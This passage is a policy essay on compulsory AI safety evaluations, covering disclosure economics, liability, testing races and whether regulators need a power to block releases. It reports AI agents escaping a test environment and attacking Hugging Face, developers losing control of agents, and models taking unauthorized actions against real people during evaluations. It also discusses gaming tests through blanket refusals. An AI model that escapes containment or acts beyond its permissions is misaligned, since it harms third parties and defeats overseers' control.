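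A more basic difference is that a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, while a company that buys an AI model mainly wants to know whether it does good work. If the model can also help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed, not the company. Some customers might even see a report of exceptional hacking ability as a reason to buy. Customers are more likely to react when a flaw threatens them directly, for example if the model leaks their data or damages their files.

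Buyers also need an alternative. Diners in Los Angeles County could choose among about 20,000 restaurants, but buyers of frontier models have only a handful of developers to choose from. If the evaluators found similar problems with all the developers' models, a buyer would have no safer product to switch to.

### Investors and employees

The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel, because most of the people who breathe a factory's emissions are not its customers. Since 1987, US law has required many industrial plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The government publishes the figures and lets companies decide how to respond, although other laws may limit the same emissions.

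In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied the first publication of the data, in 1989. He used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return expected from the market's movement that day. Companies that reported to the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out, and journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

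Reported releases fell by roughly 45% over the inventory's first decade or so, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to publication. Environmental regulation was also changing, and a fall in share prices shows only that investors cared. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* therefore examines the behavior of individual oil refineries instead of share prices, using differences between states to look for an effect of the inventory itself. Investors' reactions also varied by industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that they rewarded electric utilities for lower emissions without penalizing increases, but penalized chemical companies for increases without rewarding reductions.

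Some of the reported reductions may not have happened. Plants report their own figures, which are often estimates rather than measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many naturally occurring data sets start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. The monitor readings had a similar pattern, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were reporting these two heavily regulated chemicals inaccurately. Later work tested the whole inventory and found the expected pattern, so the problem was probably not general. Errors persisted, though, and Price (2019),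 in *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert*, noted an official warning that some of the published data were wrong.

Having CAISI test the models would avoid much of this problem, because developers would not be testing their own models. OpenAI would rely more on self-reporting in the periodic assessments of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outside assessors would review the developers' own measurements using methods that CAISI has yet to devise.

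The investors in Hamilton's study, who were not exposed to the emissions themselves, presumably sold because they expected the pollution to cost the company money through lawsuits, cleanup or new regulation. AI investors would have the same reason to care about a bad evaluation, but only if they thought that courts or legislators might act on it. The effect is also small. A loss of $4.1 million is 0.4% of the value of a $1 billion company and negligible for one worth hundreds of billions.

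Employees may have more influence, since a developer depends on a few researchers whom its rivals would hire. They might quit or refuse to work on a release if the developer ignored a serious warning about it. A published report would help them by giving people outside the safety team evidence they could discuss without leaking secrets. However, none of the older rules provides a good test of this. Researchers who own a large stake in the company may also not want to delay a profitable product.

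### When the score becomes the goal

Publishing a score also gives people a reason to improve it in ways that do no good. The clearest evidence comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Officials adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons knew things about their patients that were not in the data. Surgeons could therefore improve their rates by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

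*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It used Medicare records of elderly patients who had bypass surgery and of about 1.77 million who had heart attacks. Because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, the researchers could use the second group to see what happened to patients whom surgeons might have turned away.

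After the report cards appeared, the average severity of illness among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania fell by about 4% to 5% relative to those elsewhere. Severity was measured by how much hospital care patients had needed the year before. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in the hospital the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

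The report cards did some good, because the sickest patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies that credited New York's program with dramatic improvements had included only people who had surgery, and Dranove and colleagues also saw an improvement when they did the same.

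An AI developer can improve its model's test results by limiting which requests the model will answer. A model that refuses nearly every question about viruses will do well on a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, even though it is useless to a vaccine researcher. Evaluators should therefore also measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests, and look for risks that developers might neglect because no test covers them.

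Healthcare Economist's review of this research, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), concluded that report cards improve quality, and change which patients surgeons accept, only when the public can see them. If the same is true of AI, keeping results classified, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would probably give developers less reason to game the tests but also less reason to make their models safer.

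### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

Findings may matter again after a release has caused harm. In a negligence case, the injured party usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care that American courts still sometimes use. A defendant who didn't take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

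Suppose a stronger safeguard would cost a developer $5 million and would prevent a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. If the developer could reasonably put the chance of such an attack at one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100,000, and it could skip the safeguard without being negligent. Then evaluators report that they got past the existing safeguards in two days. The model is no more dangerous than before, but the developer now has evidence of the danger, so a court might think that one in 1,000 was a more reasonable estimate. The expected loss would then be $10 million, and skipping the safeguard would be negligent.

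California's suit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff can use a company's prior knowledge to argue that a harm was foreseeable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, and deliberately tested them without the safeguards it puts on public models. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more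 than 80 times during testing.

No court has ruled on these claims, and they concern internal testing rather than a release. OpenAI's general warnings about cyberattacks are also fairly weak evidence that it foresaw this one. A published evaluation would be much better evidence, since a plaintiff could point to a specific warning about a specific model, the date the company received it and what the company did next. Florida makes a similar argument about products already on the market in its own suit against OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT despite safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

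Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community at large. The state is not suing for negligence. It argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. That argument could matter a great deal under OpenAI's own blueprint, which would have developers publish their response to each evaluation. A company that falsely announced that it had fixed a problem might be liable for the statement as well as for any harm that followed.

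California wants civil penalties and, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), changes to how OpenAI operates. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to meet specific safety requirements. A submission-only rule sets no such requirements, but the evidence it produces could help a court impose them.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was working on a problem "every major AI lab" faces. The reply might persuade a judge that the company was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have seen the attack coming. American courts do not always accept common practice as a defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for sailing without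 working radios, although few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Liability depends on plaintiffs being able to get the evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An evaluation law could help, because a government office would already have a record of the risks. Plaintiffs can sometimes obtain a confidential report through the courts, so secrecy weakens liability less than it weakens pressure from customers. A classified report would be much harder to get. Congress could also bar plaintiffs from using evaluations, as it has barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. That might make developers more candid with evaluators, but it would remove much of their reason to fear a bad report.

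A favorable report could protect a developer in court. OpenAI's blueprint rules out a "blanket" safe harbor, but it does not say whether compliance would be a full defense or only evidence of due care, as Khan (2026) points out in a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. If compliance were a full defense, a developer that passed a hurried evaluation could face less liability than if nobody had tested the model. Khan argues that "detection without a defined consequence does not bind," and notes that the blueprint also does not say who could sue or what standard of care would apply.

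Even a clear standard may not be enough. If a criminal uses the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and investigators may be unable to establish which model he used. Damages also cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $50 billion and its model causes $500 billion of damage, 90% of the loss falls on other people, so the company has less reason to prevent it.

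### Government buyers

OpenAI has proposed banning federal agencies from using frontier models that have not been evaluated. In sensitive settings, the ban would also cover other products that rely on such models. A contractor that builds software on another company's model would have to ask whether that model had undergone a recognized evaluation, so demand for evaluations would spread to companies that do not sell to the government directly.

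How much pressure this puts on a developer depends on how much government business it has or wants, and on what counts as a recognized evaluation, which the blueprint does not define. For example, the blueprint does not specify whether agencies could buy a model that its developer released because CAISI had missed its deadline. If they could not, a developer that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to help CAISI finish on time, which would partly offset the incentive to delay the evaluation until the deadline passes.

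A bad result would reduce a developer's sales to the government only if purchasing officials read the findings and compared models on the risks that concern their agency. They could do this even with a confidential report, if CAISI shared it with them. But they would mostly be protecting the government's own systems, and a military or intelligence agency might see a model's alarming hacking ability as a reason to buy it.

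### Evidence for legislators

Findings can also lead to stricter rules. OpenAI wants CAISI to give policymakers the information they need to decide whether safeguards are adequate and how fast AI development should go. This could work without publication, since officials can brief members of Congress on classified results. But legislators who know about a danger may still do nothing, and voters and journalists cannot press them to act on a report the public has not seen.

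The Los Angeles restaurant grades show how much publicity can matter. The county had years of inspection results on file, but they had not led to grading. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously for the grading ordinance, which took effect a month after that. The county already had an inspection system that it could turn into grades almost immediately. Evaluations of AI models may similarly have little effect on the law for years, then become very useful after an incident, when legislators want to act quickly and need to know which abilities or safeguards to regulate.

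Legislators can also rely on evidence that turns out to be weak. After Jin and Leslie published their study, nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators had cited the reported reduction in foodborne illness in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. New York City alone set aside $3.2 million to set up its system. Nobody re-examined the finding until Ho and colleagues did, 16 years after it was published. AI evaluators could reduce the risk of a similar mistake by sharing enough of their data and methods for other researchers to check a result before Congress bases a law on it.

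## Why developers might not test or submit by choice

Requiring developers to have their models evaluated would be pointless if they would do so anyway and publish the results. A well-known argument in economics suggests that they would. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) showed that under certain conditions sellers voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell because buyers take silence as bad news, a result economists call unraveling.

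Suppose AI models come in five grades of safety, with equal numbers of each. Buyers would pay $10 a month for a model of grade 1, the lowest, and $10 more for each grade above it. Every developer knows its own grade and can prove it for free. If all developers keep quiet, buyers cannot tell the models apart and will pay only the average value, $30. Developers of grade 5 models can get $50 by publishing their results, so they publish. Buyers now know that a silent developer's model is grade 4 at best, and they will pay only $25 for it. That gives grade 4 developers a reason to publish, and the same reasoning then applies to grades 3 and 2.

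| Grades still silent | What buyers pay for a silent model | What the best silent model would fetch if its developer published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $30 | $50 |
| 1 to 4 | $25 | $40 |
| 1 to 3 | $20 | $30 |
| 1 and 2 | $15 | $20 |
| 1 | $10 | $10 |

In every row but the last, the developer of the safest model with an unpublished grade earns more by publishing it. The grade 1 developer gets $10 either way, but buyers can work out its grade from its silence. Buyers are then fully informed without any law, and a duty to submit models would only add costs.

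### Where unraveling stops

In practice, an evaluation takes up staff and computing power, may delay the release, and exposes the developer's secrets to outsiders. Suppose all this costs the equivalent of $12 a month per customer. The grade 5 developer publishes its result, because it then keeps $38 instead of the $30 it would get by staying silent. The grade 4 developer also publishes, because it keeps $28 instead of $25. But the grade 3 developer would keep only $18, less than the $20 that buyers will pay for a model with no published result. It stays silent, as do the developers of grades 1 and 2, so buyers can no longer tell a middling model from a dangerous one.

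Buyers may also not know whether a silent developer has any results to hide. Dye (1985) analyzed this problem for company managers and their investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. To apply it to AI, suppose there are ten developers. Five have tested their models, which received one of each grade from 1 to 5. The other five have not tested, and their models are worth $30 on average. If buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, a developer with a bad result can pretend to have none. The developers with grades 3, 4 and 5 publish. The seven silent models are worth about $26 on average, so the developers with grades 1 and 2 can sell theirs for about $26 instead of the $10 or $20 they would get by publishing.

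A submission-only rule would remove this excuse, because buyers would know that every covered developer had a result. In principle, developers might then publish their results even if the law did not require it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would lose this advantage by classifying the tests, unless officials let developers release their own reports.

Unraveling also requires buyers to care about what the test measures. If strangers get most of the benefit of safety, buyers might pay only $2 more for each grade. A grade 5 model would then sell for $4 more than an average one, and no developer would spend $12 to prove its grade.

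Lastly, a test result can become evidence in a lawsuit, as California's case against OpenAI suggests. A developer may therefore prefer not to know about a danger, and may be even less willing to publish it.

### The incentive not to find out

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they know can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows this with a model in which a seller does not know the quality of its product but can test it for free, and buyers cannot see whether it has done so. Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect a seller who says it never ran the test of hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish to avoid the lowest price. If the law punishes concealment, buyers can believe a seller who says it has no results, so it can sell at the average price without testing.

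Under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose, an untested model sells for $30, the average of the five grades. A test is equally likely to show that the model is worth $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50, so on average the developer gains nothing by testing. Even a small cost or a slight fear of lawsuits is then enough to deter it.

The ten developers in the earlier example had no duty to disclose. If one of the untested five ran a test, it could publish a good result and hide a bad one. It could expect about $34 per customer with the test and $26 without one, so it would pay up to about $8.60 per customer for the test. Developers have more reason to look for problems when they are allowed to hide the results.

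Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same trade-off for dangerous products. Requiring firms to disclose the risks they already know about benefits consumers, but firms investigate more when they can withhold bad findings, so voluntary disclosure may be better for society overall. This holds whether firms face no liability or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, the two rules have the same effect.

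President Biden's 2023 order had the weakness these papers identify, since it asked companies for the results of whatever red-teaming they had done. Mandatory testing by an evaluator avoids this weakness because the developer can't choose to remain ignorant. But if evaluators can also demand the developer's own test results, the developer has a reason to do less testing itself. A statute that gives evaluators access to internal records should therefore also require a minimum of internal testing.

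### Testing alone in a race

A developer might want to test but not do so, for fear of losing customers to a rival that skips testing. Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Testing would cost each of them $10 million, save each $40 million in lawsuits and embarrassing failures, and take a month. If only one tests, it loses $60 million in sales to the other. If both test, neither loses sales to the other. The table gives each developer's profit or loss in millions of dollars, compared with a release in which neither tests.

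| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gains 30, B gains 30 | A loses 30, B gains 60 |
| A does not test | A gains 60, B loses 30 | No change for either |

Whatever B does, A earns more by not testing, and the same is true of B. Neither tests, although both would be $30 million better off if both did. A law requiring both to test would solve the problem, and neither would have to trust the other.

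Developers are under pressure to move quickly. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, on a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between AI companies. A month's delay hurts a developer more if a rival is likely to overtake its model soon afterwards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarizes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. The report also said that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack.

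Competition does not always stop developers from acting on safety concerns, however. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28. In the example, a developer that expected testing to save it more than $70 million would test even if its rival did not. Lawsuits and public anger over the summer's hacking incidents have probably raised the amount developers expect testing to save them.

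A common duty also helps only against rivals who are subject to it. Chinese developers are the usual worry, and Axios noted in June that the US government might slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Congress could apply the duty to any model sold in the United States, but would struggle to stop people from downloading foreign models whose weights are already public.

A submission-only rule equalizes the time developers spend on testing but not the time they spend on repairs. If two companies get bad reports and only one takes another month to fix its model, that company loses sales to the other, just as it would have if it had been the only one to test.

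### Rules that suit incumbents

Even a duty that applies to everyone can favor the largest companies. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 5% from one with $100 million. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors away. The revenue thresholds in California's law and the FRONTIER Act would spare small developers, but a growing company would start to face the costs at about the time it became a serious competitor.

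OpenAI has some reason to support its own blueprint, which would override state laws and let the company release a model regardless of what CAISI found. But if the race argument is right, a developer that wants to test will also ask for a law that binds its rivals. We therefore can't infer from OpenAI's support whether it wants safer models or fewer competitors. The thresholds are better evidence of its motive, because a rule that exempts small firms does little to keep them out.

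The large companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 have also given incumbents advantages, partly because the government let some of them help write the rules.

### What developers have handed over

CAISI's agreements are the best evidence that developers will submit models without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards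 reduced or removed.

This record is better than the theory of silence might suggest, but that theory is mainly about publishing results, and the agreements cover private testing. A developer learns something useful from CAISI and risks little if the findings stay confidential. The announcement gives the total number of evaluations but does not list the models, so outsiders cannot tell which releases went untested. CAISI also has to rely on developers to fix problems through what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

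### How voluntary the reviews were in practice

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, was meant to make pre-release review a regular practice. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version would have given the government 90 days with each model and the final order cut this to 30. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that developers could ask the government whether their models were covered, give it access before other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA).

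Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic the export control directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models. The government did not publish the directive, which lasted 18 days and ended on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models returned.

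While the directive was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, after what DW described as technical testing and White House clearance.

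OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Axios' source said the company had been cooperating since before the directive, so fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. Still, a developer deciding in late June whether to volunteer a model had good reason to think that refusing could keep it from releasing the model. Whether officials may lawfully apply such pressure is a constitutional question.

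In practice, OpenAI faced something close to licensing, with no statute specifying who decided, on what grounds or how quickly. A submission-only rule would have given the government less power over GPT-5.6 than it used. Some investors also disliked the uncertainty. Axios quotes Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and supports clear regulation, as complaining that it is "hard to build when there's a moving target."

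### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the rules for these reviews. They finished by August 1, and on August 4 the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft in late July and submitted edits. The White House declined to publish the framework, and CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10.

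Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, conducts the review, and the company's own employees may have limited access to the model during that time. This limit would make volunteering less attractive, because it could interrupt the company's own research.

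The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This would spare their developers a review, but some developers told Nolan that customers might switch to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, describes a letter from more than 25 organizations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. The organizations argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. A small company can prepare for even an expensive rule, but only if it can see the rule. Secrecy also creates the problem Dye described, because buyers who do not know which models the government reviewed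 cannot tell a developer with a bad result from one that never submitted its model.

In November, PBS News described an informal reporting line from CAISI to the White House. A developer may also hesitate to submit a model if it worries that political officials will see early findings and use them against it, especially after the June directive. The public may suspect those officials of softening a bad result for a favored company. A statute could address both worries by specifying who receives the findings and when.

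### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign. According to Rugaber and colleagues, each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

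The accord originally had no dates. Stan reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) that the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force in early December. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold its first board review. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

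Even if every company meets these deadlines, the accord will not achieve what a submission-only rule would. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed without finding out how dangerous its next model is. The board that reads the auditor's report also answers to shareholders, who gain from an early release. According to the accord itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and a company that has already hired an auditor would find it cheaper to comply with such a law.

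### Britain's institute

Britain has relied on voluntary access since it founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute is part of a government department, and Parliament has given it no power to demand access to a model, but developers have let it run serious tests. Nolan reports that in July 2026, with some safeguards off, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the institute's evaluations. The institute disclosed this even though it depends on both companies for future access.

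Developers can also choose when to cooperate. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google denied breaking the pledge. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, but the results come too late to warn the first users.

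Few governments have gone further. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places with no frontier developer of their own. They found that only the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies they examined had the power to act on their own findings.

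British governments have given two main reasons for delaying binding rules on AI. In February 2024 the Conservative government argued that rules introduced too early could miss the real risks, become outdated and slow innovation. Labour then won power promising to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. The worry about outdated rules is a better argument against fixed safety standards than against a submission-only rule, which lets evaluators change their tests as models improve. The diplomatic reason applies to any binding duty on American companies, and it is somewhat weaker now that the US government has itself held back an American model for review.

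## Compulsory evaluation compared with a power to block release

A law that requires developers to submit their models for safety evaluation could also let officials block the release of dangerous ones. Critics of evaluation-only rules think the requirement achieves little without that power, because information is useful only if it might change what someone does.

Decision theory makes this idea precise. Suppose someone must choose an action a, with a payoff U that depends on a fact she does not know, and she can first see a test result r. The value of the test to her is

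E[maxₐ E(U | a, r)] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is her expected payoff if she chooses after seeing the result, and the second is her expected payoff if she chooses without seeing it. If she would take the same action whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test has no value.

A free test can't hurt someone who bears all the consequences of her choice, since she can ignore it. But when a company releases an AI model, other people may bear most of the harm, so a result that would persuade the public to wait may not persuade the company. If the company releases the model anyway, the public has paid for an evaluation and gained nothing.

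This argument, taken strictly, applies only if developers ignore every finding, but OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, although no law required it to. The critics' better argument is that developers will act on warnings when doing so requires little sacrifice and ignore the rest, and that the ignored warnings may well concern the worst dangers.

### A missed deadline becomes permission

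In the Institute for Security + Technology's markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan argues that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one, because an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in practice a government red team with a disclosure requirement. A developer that disagrees with a finding faces bad publicity before the release and possible liability after any harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but calls catastrophic risk the weakest point in the design. A developer could still release a model despite a published warning, and damages paid after a biological attack would not undo it.

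Khan also criticizes letting companies release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, because this makes the rule weakest when the office is most overloaded. The office could easily be overloaded if several companies finished new models in the same month. Khan estimates that an early House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. At that funding level, computing power would be a smaller problem than hiring experts whom the industry also wants and building classified computing facilities.

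One of Khan's remedies is a time-limited extension. Suppose the statute allowed 30 days for an evaluation and a single extension of 30 more. An overloaded office would have twice as long, and the developer would still know the longest its launch could be delayed. This would fix much of the problem without creating a veto, because the office could extend the evaluation only if its work was unfinished, not because the result was bad.

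Khan sees some merit in OpenAI's design, which avoids giving a single government censor power over a company's release. But it does this by removing the only mechanism in the system that could block a release.

### When a veto is worth more than a warning

An example with invented figures shows what the choice between compulsory evaluation alone and a power to block release depends on. Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that an evaluation raises an alarm on 70% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Holding back a safe model costs $200 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. Under a power to block, every alarm stops the release. If evaluation is compulsory but the developer decides whether to release, it holds back the model after 60% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

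Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the evaluators catch 14 of them. They also raise false alarms on 49 of the 980 safe models, so only 22% of the alarms are true.

If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm, the veto prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $1 billion = $14 million of harm per model evaluated. It also causes 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 million = $9.8 million of losses from needless holds, for a net gain of $4.2 million. Under a submission-only rule, the developer prevents 60% of the $14 million, or $8.4 million, and incurs 10% of the $9.8 million, or about $1 million. The weaker rule therefore does better, with a net gain of $7.4 million. The table shows each rule's net gain over releasing every model untested, for different sizes of harm.

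| Harm done by a dangerous model | Average gain per model with a veto | Average gain per model with submission alone |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | −$2.8 million | $3.2 million |
| $1 billion | $4.2 million | $7.4 million |
| $10 billion | $130 million | $83 million |

Compulsory evaluation and a veto over release are equally good when the harm is about $1.6 billion, and the veto is better above that. Below $700 million, the veto is worse than having no rule.

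The submission-only rule does well here only because the developer is good at telling true alarms from false ones. If the developer heeded 60% of both kinds, the rule would deliver 60% of the veto's gain, so it could never beat a veto that does more good than harm. A developer might be able to tell the alarms apart, since it knows its own model better than an outside evaluator does. But it also loses money whenever it holds a model back and bears only part of the harm if it releases a dangerous one, so it has a motive to dismiss true alarms as false.

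The point at which the veto becomes better depends heavily on the assumptions. It would fall to about $800 million if the developer heeded only 20% of true alarms, and rise to about $4.7 billion if the test raised false alarms on 15% of safe models.

The example also leaves out the cost of the evaluations and treats a held model as lost for good, although a developer would usually repair it and try again. It counts a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, which few people would accept if the larger loss included thousands of deaths. It also assumes that the possibility of a veto changes nobody's behavior. A developer that feared a veto might build a safer model, or might show the evaluators as little as possible. Evaluators might hesitate to raise an alarm that would cost a company $200 million.

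Real officials also would not have to block a model after every alarm. Suppose they investigated each alarm and blocked 90% of the flagged models that were dangerous and 30% of those that were safe. For harm of $1 billion, the average gain would be $9.7 million, more than under either rule in the table. A discretionary power could therefore be the best of the three if officials used it to separate true alarms from false ones.

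### Reasons to stop short of a veto

Officials may not yet be able to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, how much AI is speeding up its own development, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI would have CAISI develop some of these methods with the companies it is meant to evaluate. Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. This is a problem under any rule, but a power to block release would make it worse, because companies would have much more to gain from a lenient benchmark.

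Officials with a veto may also be too cautious. If they allow a model that later causes a disaster, they will be blamed, but few people will notice the medical research or new businesses lost to a mistaken refusal. Delay under licensing causes similar losses, even if officials never judge the model dangerous.

A president could also use a power to block releases to punish an uncooperative company or favor a friendly one. Axios reported that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the government's access to the company's models. But the administration did this, and issued the June export control directive, without any evaluation statute, so refusing to create a blocking power would not protect developers from the powers officials already have. A statute that set clear grounds for blocking a release and gave developers quick access to a court might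 protect them better, if it also limited the use of those other powers against the same risks.

The remaining reason to wait is that evaluators could learn from a few years of testing before legislators decide what counts as a pass. As long as a test has no legal consequences, evaluators can drop it as soon as they find it doesn't work. Khan points out that an agency revising binding requirements has to invite public comment and give reasons for each change. This process protects companies from arbitrary rules, but it is slow for a field where models change every few months.

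Better tests would also make a later veto more valuable. If evaluators in the example cut false alarms from 5% of safe models to 1%, the veto's average gain at $1 billion of harm would rise from $4.2 million to $12 million. The veto would then be the better rule for any harm above about $315 million.

However, if the harm at stake is $10 billion, waiting and relying on submission alone loses about $47 million per model compared with a veto, or nearly $1 billion a year if developers release 20 frontier models. The chance to learn more by waiting is therefore a good reason to exclude ordinary risks from a veto for now, but a weak reason to leave the government unable to stop a likely catastrophe.

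### Anthropic's changing proposals

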